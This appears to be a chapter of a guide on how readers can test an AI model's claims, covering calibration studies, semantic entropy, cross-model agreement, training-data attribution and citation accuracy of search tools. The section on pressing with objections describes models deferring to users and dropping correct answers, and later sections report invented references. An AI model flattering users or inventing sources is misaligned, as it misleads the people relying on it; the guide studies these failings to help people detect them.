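A recent change to Rule 801 shows how much weight American law puts on questioning. Suppose a witness told a police officer that the getaway car was red, then testifies at trial that it was blue. Under the old Rule 801(d)(1)(A), jurors could use the earlier statement as a reason to doubt the witness, but not as proof that the car was red unless the witness had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. The amendment drops that condition, so jurors may accept either version, although a judge can still exclude the earlier one under Rule 403 if it would do much more harm than good. The amendment took effect on December 1. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's order, it applies to cases that begin after that date and, where just and practicable, to those already pending.

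The rules committee approved the change by 8 votes to 1. Furman explains that the committee thought the hearsay dangers "largely nonexistent" for such statements, because the speaker is in court and jurors can watch them deny the inconsistency or try to explain it away. In a document from U.S. Courts, the committee responded to concerns that informal statements would be hard to prove by saying they are no harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact.

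If a model gives a dose limit of 1,000 milligrams in one session and 500 in another, the chat logs show both answers. The reader may believe either, as a juror may when a witness makes inconsistent statements. But the witness might recall that the light was poor, whereas a model in a new session has no record of the old one. If the user pastes in the earlier answer and asks about the difference, the model generates its explanation by the same token-by-token prediction that produced the two doses. Readers can therefore learn more from how a model's answers vary than from its explanations of them.

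### Asking how sure the model is

The easiest question to ask is "How confident are you, from 0 to 100%?" Users can take the percentage literally only if the model has good *calibration*, which means that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and 2026 and asked for a probability with each answer. They graded the probabilities with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% will score 0.1875 on average.

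Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, despite being newer than several of the other models. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on questions such as one asking for the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Nobody can work out the answer to such questions by reasoning, and the same is true of the question about the little-known researcher's birthday.

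Models appear worse calibrated on very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) listed calibration errors of 34 to 89 percentage points in August 2025, and the most accurate model on the list got only 25% of the questions right. These results probably exaggerate the problem, because the organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had already got wrong, which in effect selected for cases where a model's confidence would be misplaced.

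Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026), who works at the company Toryx, tested models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the answers right and Gemini got 84%. Claude Fable 5 also got 97% right, with an average confidence of only 89%. Sánchez also reports that on harder questions, where the models had to find the evidence in a folder of documents, they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

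Even badly inflated confidence can help rank claims. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Still, it settled three of the eight conjectures it had put at 80–89%, and only two of the 42 it had put at 50–59%. A user can correct for the inflation by asking the same model about similar facts they already know. If it states 90% confidence for each of ten colleagues' birthdays and gets four right, its 90% for the researcher's birthday should count as something like 40%.

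A model's stated confidence is unreliable partly because it poorly reflects information the model contains. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside several models that tracked quite well whether their answers were right, but their stated confidence depended on a different, almost unrelated signal. Steering the stated confidence to match the first signal made it much more accurate, but this requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Stated confidence is least informative in small models. Those with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

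It may not matter much whether the user asks about the model's confidence before or after it answers. On trivia questions, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was barely better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was slightly worse. So a user can ask how likely the model is to know the researcher's birthday before seeing a precise date that could sway them.

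### Asking again in a fresh session

A model that has learned a fact well will usually give the same answer each time it is asked, while a guess is likely to change. The question should be repeated in new sessions with any memory feature turned off, because within one conversation the first answer becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes the same answer more likely.

*Semantic entropy* measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) made it well known as a way to detect false answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their method catches only some kinds of false answer, but that it also works on questions unlike those used to develop it. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the software asks the model the same question several times, groups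 answers that mean the same thing, and computes

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. A second program usually does the grouping by checking whether answers imply each other, but for dates a person can do it by eye.

Suppose a user asks for the researcher's birthday ten times. Seven answers give April 9, 1961, two give April 6, 1961, and one gives September 2, 1963. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

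−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten different dates would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because the seven matching answers might include four that say "April 9, 1961", two that say "9 April 1961" and one that says "the ninth of April, 1961". Treating each wording as a separate answer would raise the entropy to 1.47 and greatly overstate the model's uncertainty about the date.

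Seven matching answers out of ten suggest that the model is not picking dates at random, since random picks from 365 days would hardly ever agree so often. But they do not mean that the date has a 70% chance of being right. The model may have learned the person's birthday or that of someone else with the same name. A less common answer can also be the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models and found that in 16% to 47% of their false answers, depending on the model, the right answer had a probability of at least 20%.

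In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case described in ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, Judge Jonathan Schopf of Saratoga County, New York, asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot the same question on three computers. The beneficiary of a trust claimed he had lost money because his aunt, the trustee, sold a rental property in the Bahamas in 2022 instead of 2004, and his expert witness had used Copilot to cross-check a calculation of the loss. Schopf asked what $250,000 invested in a certain Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. The answers were $949,070, $948,209 and $951,000.

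At most one of these figures can be exactly right. If each counts as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. But the figures differ by only 0.3%, so if those within 1% of each other count as the same answer, the entropy is 0. Which grouping is better depends on how the figure will be used. An investor who only wants to know whether the money would have roughly quadrupled can ignore the differences. The three figures could be close to each other and still be far from the truth, so a court that may award damages needs a calculation that someone can reproduce.

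Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It answered that experts should always verify them, and the news site Ars Technica concluded that Copilot had less faith in its output than the expert did. But Copilot would probably give the same general warning about a correct figure, so the three different figures are better evidence that the calculation was unreliable. Schopf concluded that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI, and that a court should hold a hearing before admitting it. The beneficiary lost anyway, because he had not proved that his aunt did anything wrong.

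Rewording a question exposes more errors than repeating it exactly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put trivia questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model got a question wrong, they tried about ten rewordings, along with different instructions and settings. In 62% of cases, at least one attempt produced the right answer. But with 30 rewordings, a typical question of this kind got a right answer only about once in every six to eight attempts, so taking the most common answer would often have kept the error. When the answers vary, it is safer to look the fact up.

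In that study, the models also expressed doubt far more often when the instructions included a sentence inviting them to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With instructions that asked only for an answer, the models were wrong every time and never expressed doubt on 36% of the questions they had first got wrong. With the added sentence, that share fell to 4%, and the share on which they never found the right answer but expressed doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%. Larger models may respond differently, but the sentence is easy to add.

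Semantic entropy always requires several answers, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so developers want ways to get the same information with less computation. One option is a *probe*, a small program that estimates the entropy from the model's internal state during a single answer. Another is to compute the entropy of the token probabilities in one answer, which *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports is much better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the developer doesn't release the probabilities, a second model can score the text instead, but that measures the second model's uncertainty. These methods are not much use to someone typing into a chatbot, but that person can repeat the question. For a birthday, two or three repeats may be enough, because a model that is guessing will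 often give a different date the second time.

### Pressing the model with objections

A model's training rewards agreement with users, so it may go along with a leading question, as a friendly witness might. Judges usually restrict leading questions when the witness is friendly for that reason. They usually allow them on cross-examination, partly because an opponent's witness is unlikely to go along with them. If a user writes "That's wrong" and the model gives a new date, the first date may have been a guess, or the model may have abandoned a correct answer because the user objected.

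A retraction is stronger evidence that an answer was false if the model gives up false answers more readily than true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bluntly insisting the model is wrong makes it abandon 60% of its false answers and 50% of its true ones. If we were 70% confident in the original answer, a retraction would lower our confidence only to 66%. Now suppose a neutral request, such as "Please check that again", makes the model abandon 40% of its false answers and 5% of its true ones. A retraction would then lower our confidence from 70% to about 23%, and a repeated answer would raise it to about 79%. The neutral request is more informative because it puts less pressure on the model to defer to the user.

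A user can test whether a model is deferring to them by suggesting a different wrong answer in each of two sessions. For example, they could say in one session that they thought the Peace of Westphalia was signed in 1647, and in the other that they thought it was 1649. A model that answers 1648 both times has learned the date firmly. If it accepts whichever year the user suggests, neither its agreement nor a retraction after an objection is evidence of the date.

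If an objection contains new information, a changed answer does not by itself show that the model was guessing. Suppose the model gives a limit of 1,000 milligrams, the user mentions that the patient's kidneys barely work, and the model changes the limit to 500. Both figures may be right for different patients. If the model retracts a calculation because it has found a multiplication error, the reader can check the multiplication and ignore the retraction.

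A model has no record of where it learned the date, so if you ask it "How do you know?", as you naturally would a human witness, its answer is also an unsourced claim.

### Asking a second model

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they often make the same mistakes. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence for a claim than agreement between two independent sources.

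*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree on more errors, but models from different companies were not always independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 had no publicly stated connection, yet they chose the same option on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

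More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. This makes one leading model a weaker check on another. Having the second model grade the first one's answer doesn't solve this, because a grader that shares the mistake will mark the answer correct.

Later results from a specialized field were worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but majority voting provided no way to identify which one.

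These figures make it possible to estimate what a second opinion is worth. Suppose the reader's credence in the first model's answer is 0.80. Suppose also that the second model is right 90% of the time when the first is right, and wrong 70% of the time when the first is wrong. These three numbers are invented. If the second model agrees, the new credence depends on how often two wrong models choose the same error:

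| How often two wrong models choose the same error | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Credence after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (chance, with three wrong options) | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| 60% (71 models, general questions) | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| 87% (Colombian law) | 1.5 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the second model's agreement removes only a little over a quarter of the reader's doubt.

Two models that guess independently can easily agree on a multiple-choice question, but they will rarely guess the same birthday. If both give April 9, 1961, they probably both learned it from somewhere, but that could be a single page with a mistake in it. When three chatbots gave different titles for Kalai's dissertation, at least two had to be wrong.

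Strong agreement among models can occasionally show that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that 37 models had all answered incorrectly, according to the key. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or the question had more than one right answer.

### Falsehoods that survive questioning

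Asking a question again detects guesses because guesses vary. It cannot detect an error that the model has learned firmly because, as *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) points out, a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer with high probability. Farquhar and colleagues said their method was not meant for such errors. They called the unstable errors it does target "confabulations". Kim, Gal and colleagues use the same word for almost the opposite kind of error, one that the model makes confidently and that no rewording corrects.

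A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from a small Llama model, and for about 12% of its hallucinations all ten were identical. In Kim, Gal and colleagues' study, few persistent errors remained once the models could say "I don't know", but detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained.

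Suppose a model gives ten identical answers for 80% of the birthdays it gets right (an invented figure) and for 12% of those it gets wrong. Ten identical answers would then have a likelihood ratio of about 6.7, and would raise credence in the researcher's stated birthday from 0.5 to 0.87. This is a large gain for a few minutes' work, because the main danger with an obscure birthday is that the model is guessing.

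With the dose, an outdated figure or a missing condition is a bigger danger than a guess. An outdated limit can pass all these tests, because the model may give it in every session with high confidence, and a second model trained on the same old pages will probably give it too. Asking the model what the limit depends on is more useful. If the answer is kidney function, the patient knows what to look for on the label.

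## Tracing a claim to the training data

If a model has learned an outdated dose limit, the error may go undetected however many times the model is questioned, because every answer comes from the same weights. Another way to check the claim is to go back to the text the model learned from. *Training-data attribution* tries to identify the training documents that contain the claim or that led the model to make it.

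### Documents that state a claim and documents that caused it

Suppose a model gives 1,000 milligrams as the daily limit for the kidney patient. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the search for training documents that state this limit *corroborative attribution*. *Contributive attribution* is the search for training documents that caused the model to give the limit, meaning that the model would have been less likely to do so without them.

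The training documents that cause a model to make a claim may differ from the ones that state it. One page might give the little-known researcher's birthday correctly but affect the weights too little for the model to recall it. If the model then guesses April 9, 1961, the guess comes from pages about other people, perhaps scientists of the same generation, that don't mention the researcher.

A reader who wants to know whether a claim is true mostly needs documents that state it, because the reader can then ask whether their authors were in a position to know. The training data that led the model to make the claim matters more to a developer who wants to correct the model, but it can also help a reader tell whether the model learned the claim or guessed it.

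### Matching the words of an answer

The most direct method is to search the training text for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For one of these models, that means searching 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works as follows:

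1. **Index.** Before anyone asks a question, the software sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it. All the places where "Peace of Westphalia" occurs end up next to each other, like neighboring entries in a dictionary. The software can then find a phrase in about 40 steps, by repeatedly halving the part of the list where it could be.
2. **Match.** Starting from each token of the answer, the software finds the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the training text. A passage may not continue into the next sentence or cut a word in half. If one passage lies inside another, the software keeps only the longer one.
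3. **Filter.** For each passage, the software multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training text. It keeps the passages with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favors long and unusual passages. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the text have a product of 10⁻¹⁰, while three tokens that each make up 0.001% have a product of 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter passage wins.
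4. **Retrieve.** The software fetches up to ten documents for each remaining passage, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges passages that overlap.
5. **Rank.** The software sorts the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives a document a high score if it shares many words, especially rare ones, with the query. The query here is the user's question plus the model's answer.

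In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the passages and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, rate the relevance of the documents from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Only 63% of the top documents scored 2 or 3, and the rest were too general or about something else. Even a 3 shows only that the document is on the right subject, so a page that wrongly dated the Peace of Westphalia to 1649 could get one.

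Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. The words "signed in 1648" might match a page about a different treaty, and a page might repeat a claim in order to refute it. The researchers still suggest using the tool for fact checking. In their example, a model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found those words in a training document, with a link to the original web page. The match proves little, but the user can read the page and judge its publisher.

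Word-for-word matching is very reliable when the wording has not changed, but much less so when it has. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of OLMoTrace that found the source of all 192 passages copied from training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested word-for-word matching on computer code with renamed variables. On longer passages, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower, out of 100, than a method that compares many small fragments. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that the accuracy of ordinary keyword search also fell sharply when software paraphrased the queries. For the researcher's birthday, a search for "born on April 9, 1961" would miss a page that says "b. 9.4.61".

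Finding the same words many times is also weak evidence of truth. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often the wording of questions and answers appeared in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. When a right answer and a wrong one are picked at random, the right one belongs to the question with the more common wording only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The most common answers were often wrong, apparently because they were stock phrases. A useful match for the birthday therefore has to connect the date to the researcher, since "April 9, 1961" alone must appear on many pages.

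### Estimating which documents caused an answer

The ideal way to find a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again, and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Nobody can do this for billions of documents. *Influence functions* estimate the result from a single trained model, with the formula

influence = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training example)

Here "query" means the question together with the model's answer. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one number per model parameter, showing how much the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The Hessian, H, is a table showing how each of those numbers, averaged over the training data, changes as each parameter changes. The symbol ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

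The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training example pushes on the parameters, H⁻¹ converts the push into a movement, and the query's gradient shows what the movement does to the answer. Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradients are 0.5 for the training example and 0.4 for the query, and H is 2. The influence is −0.4 × ½ × 0.5 = −0.1. The negative sign means that giving the example more weight in training would lower the loss on the answer, so the example supports the answer. (Some researchers leave out the minus sign because they measure the effect of removing the example.)

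The calculation takes a lot of computation because H has a row and a column for every parameter, which means 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. The method also needs a gradient for every training document. Researchers therefore replace H with a simpler approximation and compress the gradients. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss. Neural networks rarely reach such a point, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting the data.

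Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, introduced *fact tracing*, the problem of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. They chose facts that the language model mT5 did not know and trained it further on sentences stating them, so they knew which sentences had taught it each fact. They then tested how well various methods could pick those sentences out of a few hundred candidates. A method scored 1 if the first correct sentence on its list was at the top, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. The average of these scores is the *mean reciprocal rank*.

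BM25, which compares only words and doesn't use the model, scored 0.78, while the best attribution method scored 0.68. On invented facts about made-up entities, with varied wording, a simplified influence method beat BM25, with a perfect 1.00 against 0.88. One likely reason for the reversal is that mT5's original training already included similar sentences about the real facts, which spread the influence over many documents and left little for any one sentence to add.

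### When influential documents do not state the fact

That experiment used a small set of candidates. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) that their 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on. Their influence method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient for each passage to 65,536 numbers, but the resulting index still takes up 87 terabytes.

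They ran 5,415 factual queries and had another model judge whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. A manual check found about one in eight of these judgments wrong. Separately, they trained the original model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table also includes Gecko, which searches for text with a similar meaning.

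| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affect the model's answer. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% only shared all or part of a name with it. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a California professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have produced the Ethiopian capital because the name is Ethiopian. Some results were noise, such as a podcast announcement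 that ranked first for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

The second measure probably favors TrackStar, because an influence formula estimates something close to the effect of one more training step. It also reveals little about what the model learned early in training. Chang and colleagues suspect that this limitation affects very common facts, for which the gradients may be small by the end of training.

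Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more direct test by training small models twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences that supported certain facts. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one. On 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supports, the share the model got right fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The drop was small partly because the model trained without those sentences missed 261 of the roughly 660 facts the first version got right, but also got some right that the first had missed. It still got around 400 of the 660 right. It may have worked some of them out from other text or guessed them from the listed options, and the researchers may have missed some supporting sentences.

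When removing sentences made the model lose a fact, the researchers knew those sentences had mattered, so a good influence method should have found them. Only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. The models were tiny by current standards, and Chang and colleagues found that influential passages state the fact more often as models grow. But both studies indicate that a list of influential documents is a poor place to look for support.

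Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual calculation. They take a sentence the model has produced and make two altered copies of the model, one more likely to produce the sentence and one less likely. They then compare the two copies' losses on every training passage and rank the passages with the largest differences as most influential. Their hypothesis is that if learning the sentence affects how well the model predicts a passage, then learning the passage affected the sentence.

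The researchers tried this on 25 sentences from a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. One training step on the ten passages that their method ranked highest changed the probability of a sentence by 78% on average, compared with 57% for BM25's top ten. BM25 did better when each method could choose only one passage (159% against 134%). In a separate test with literary texts, the researchers retrained the model without the top passages for four sentences. This made the sentences less likely than removing the passages chosen by other methods did. This is good evidence that the method finds real causes, but only for four sentences and a very small model. The method also has to run both copies over the whole training set for every sentence, which would be extremely slow with trillions of tokens.

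Different methods can give different lists, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody with an interest in the result could report only the convenient one. A publisher who wants payment and a developer who does not want to pay could each find a method that supports their side.

### Decoys, paraphrases and repeated facts

It is hard to be sure where a model learned a real fact. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem by writing 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist, and training nine models on them. They also trained the models on paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and on decoys. A decoy shares the original article's subject and much of its wording, but omits or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. A method based only on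 text similarity will tend to choose the decoys.

The researchers asked the models questions in five ways and checked whether a correct source appeared among the top ten documents. They compared their best method, a program trained to tell real sources from decoys, with the best of eleven ordinary text searches.

| How the question was asked | Best text search | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
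| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| With many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirectly, or in several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Even the trained program missed the source for nearly a quarter of the plain questions and more than four fifths of the indirect ones. Real training sets contain billions of documents, so finding the right one is presumably harder. Li and colleagues also caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer but does not prove that the document caused the answer.

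Most real facts appear in more than one document, which makes them harder for influence methods to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. They then measured what share of a fact's documents each method ranked at the top. For a method called TRAK, that share fell from about 90% with one document per fact to less than 10% with 50. For another method, EK-FAC, it fell from 70% to 45%. Adding decoys that imitated the form of the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

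The researchers traced much of the problem to how these methods measure loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, the usual loss is −log p. Its gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of an alternative, −log(p/(1 − p)). When a model has learned a fact well enough that p is 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the alternative one. The few words that state the fact then have little effect on the document's score, which mostly reflects the rest of the text. When the researchers switched to the alternative and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Influence methods may therefore improve quickly, though these tests used invented facts and a model with 4 billion parameters.

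### What a successful trace adds

A successful trace gives the reader a document, but the document may be wrong. Tracing the claim that people use only 10% of their brains would turn up many training documents, all of which either repeat the mistake or correct it. Readers can judge a document by asking the usual questions about hearsay, such as whether its author was in a position to know and had any reason to mislead. A university biography would be much more convincing evidence of the researcher's birthday than an anonymous forum post.

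Failing to find a document can be even more informative than finding one, because an index of all the training text, unlike the model's weights, is a nearly complete record. Suppose someone searches the index for the researcher's name near the stated date, in every common format. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that such a page exists for 95% of the birthdays the model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, since some pages contain errors or describe someone else with the same name. Finding a page would raise a credence of 0.5 in the stated birthday to about 0.83. Finding none would lower it to about 0.06, because the model probably guessed.

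Tracing can also show that an answer that seems wrong is correct. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 queries for which their model's answer did not match the answer key. For 28.5% of them, they found training passages that stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor where the key had "comedian", and he is both. Most of the influential passages for the wrong answers matched only part of the query, which suggests that the model was often guessing.

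A trace adds almost nothing for a date as well known as that of the Peace of Westphalia. Thousands of documents probably state it, and removing any one of them would not noticeably change the model. OLMoTrace would show at most ten of these documents for each matching passage, which might help a reader see whether the sources are independent or copied from each other, but few readers need to know that here.

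Some claims have no single source because the model combined several. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu and infers that he was born in Hawaii. A search for documents stating that he was born in Hawaii could miss the one about Honolulu. That inference is safe, but others are not. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the top passage for a query about a man's native language gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Dutch is a sensible guess, though people born in Amsterdam can grow up speaking another language. In such cases the reader has to check both the facts and the inference drawn from them.

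Calculations are even harder to trace to a source. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answers to factual questions often appeared in the training documents that most influenced the models' responses, but the answers to simple mathematical problems usually did not. The most influential documents for the mathematical problems tended to show how to solve similar ones.

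Tracing the claim about the dose could help the patient most by showing how old its sources are. If every page that gives 1,000 milligrams is several years old, the patient has reason to suspect that the limit has changed, though checking the current label would be a faster way to find out.

### Who can run a trace

OLMoTrace would work for any language model, but only for someone who has all of the model's training data, which few developers publish. Zhang and colleagues chose RedPajama partly because it was one of the few good models whose weights and full training text were both available. None of these methods works with the weights alone, and users of most leading commercial models have neither the weights nor the training data. The companies could run traces themselves and show users the results, but they might be reluctant to expose private or copyrighted text.

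Developers could also make tracing easier by labeling documents before training, as Khalifa and colleagues did with their identifiers. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach from methods that work backward from a finished answer. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model with tags that identify the sources of its training data, so that the model can report where an answer came from as it writes the answer. For comparison, keyword search never found the right origin on one set of short answers. But a user cannot add labels to a model that a company has already trained.

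Someone with a claim from a closed model could ask an OLMo model the same question and trace its answer. If the claim appears in OLMo's training data, it was probably available to other developers too, though this doesn't show that the closed model learned it there. Not finding the claim in OLMo's data is less informative. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) points out that a model may have learned something from proprietary documents that nobody else can cite.

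For most readers, the lack of access matters less than it seems. Keyword search was the best method for finding passages that state a real fact, and it works without the model, so an ordinary web search is a good partial substitute. A web search can also find pages written after the model's training ended, such as a drug label with a new dose limit. It can't show whether the model learned the birthday from a particular page, or whether the training data included any page that stated it.

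## Checking the citations that a search-connected model gives

For most readers, a web search is the best available check on a model's claim. Many AI products now search the web themselves and show links next to their answers. But a link may not work, or may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim, and since 2023 researchers have been measuring how often this happens.

### How a claim gets its citation

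*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) describes the setup most products use. Software divides documents into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It also turns the question into a list, fetches the passages with the most similar lists, and gives them to the model.

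A search-connected model can produce citations in three ways, which *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs* compares on questions about hospital records. The model can write the citations along with the answer, write the answer first and add citations afterward, or receive a fixed set of passages and write an answer from those alone. In all three cases, the reader sees the same thing, a sentence with a link after it.

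Suppose a chatbot tells the kidney patient to take no more than 1,000 milligrams a day and links to a page. The citation can fail in four ways:

- The page does not exist, because the model invented the reference.
- The page exists but does not give this limit.
- The page gives the limit, but the model got the number from its weights and the link came later.
- The page gives the limit and the model used it, but the page is outdated, unreliable or itself the work of an AI model.

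*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, gives readers three questions to ask about a citation. Does the source exist? Does it support this particular claim? Is it adequate for what the user intends to do? A list of links often answers only the first question, and sometimes a listed source doesn't exist. Readers can answer all three by opening the cited page, though they usually can't tell whether the model used it.

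### Invented references

A model without search produces a reference the same way it produces a birthday. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, had two older models write short papers with references. They found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited and 18% of those GPT-4 cited did not exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, also without search, on ten topics in the intensive care of brain and nerve conditions. The rate of invented references differed between topics. This would fit the argument that models err most on rare facts, but the researchers treat the pattern only as a hypothesis because a single expert chose the topics.

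Search-connected models have real web addresses to copy, but in early 2025 they still often gave wrong or invented citations. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), from Columbia University's Tow Center, tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from 200 news articles, asking each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results, but the AI tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links, and in 200 tests of Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages.

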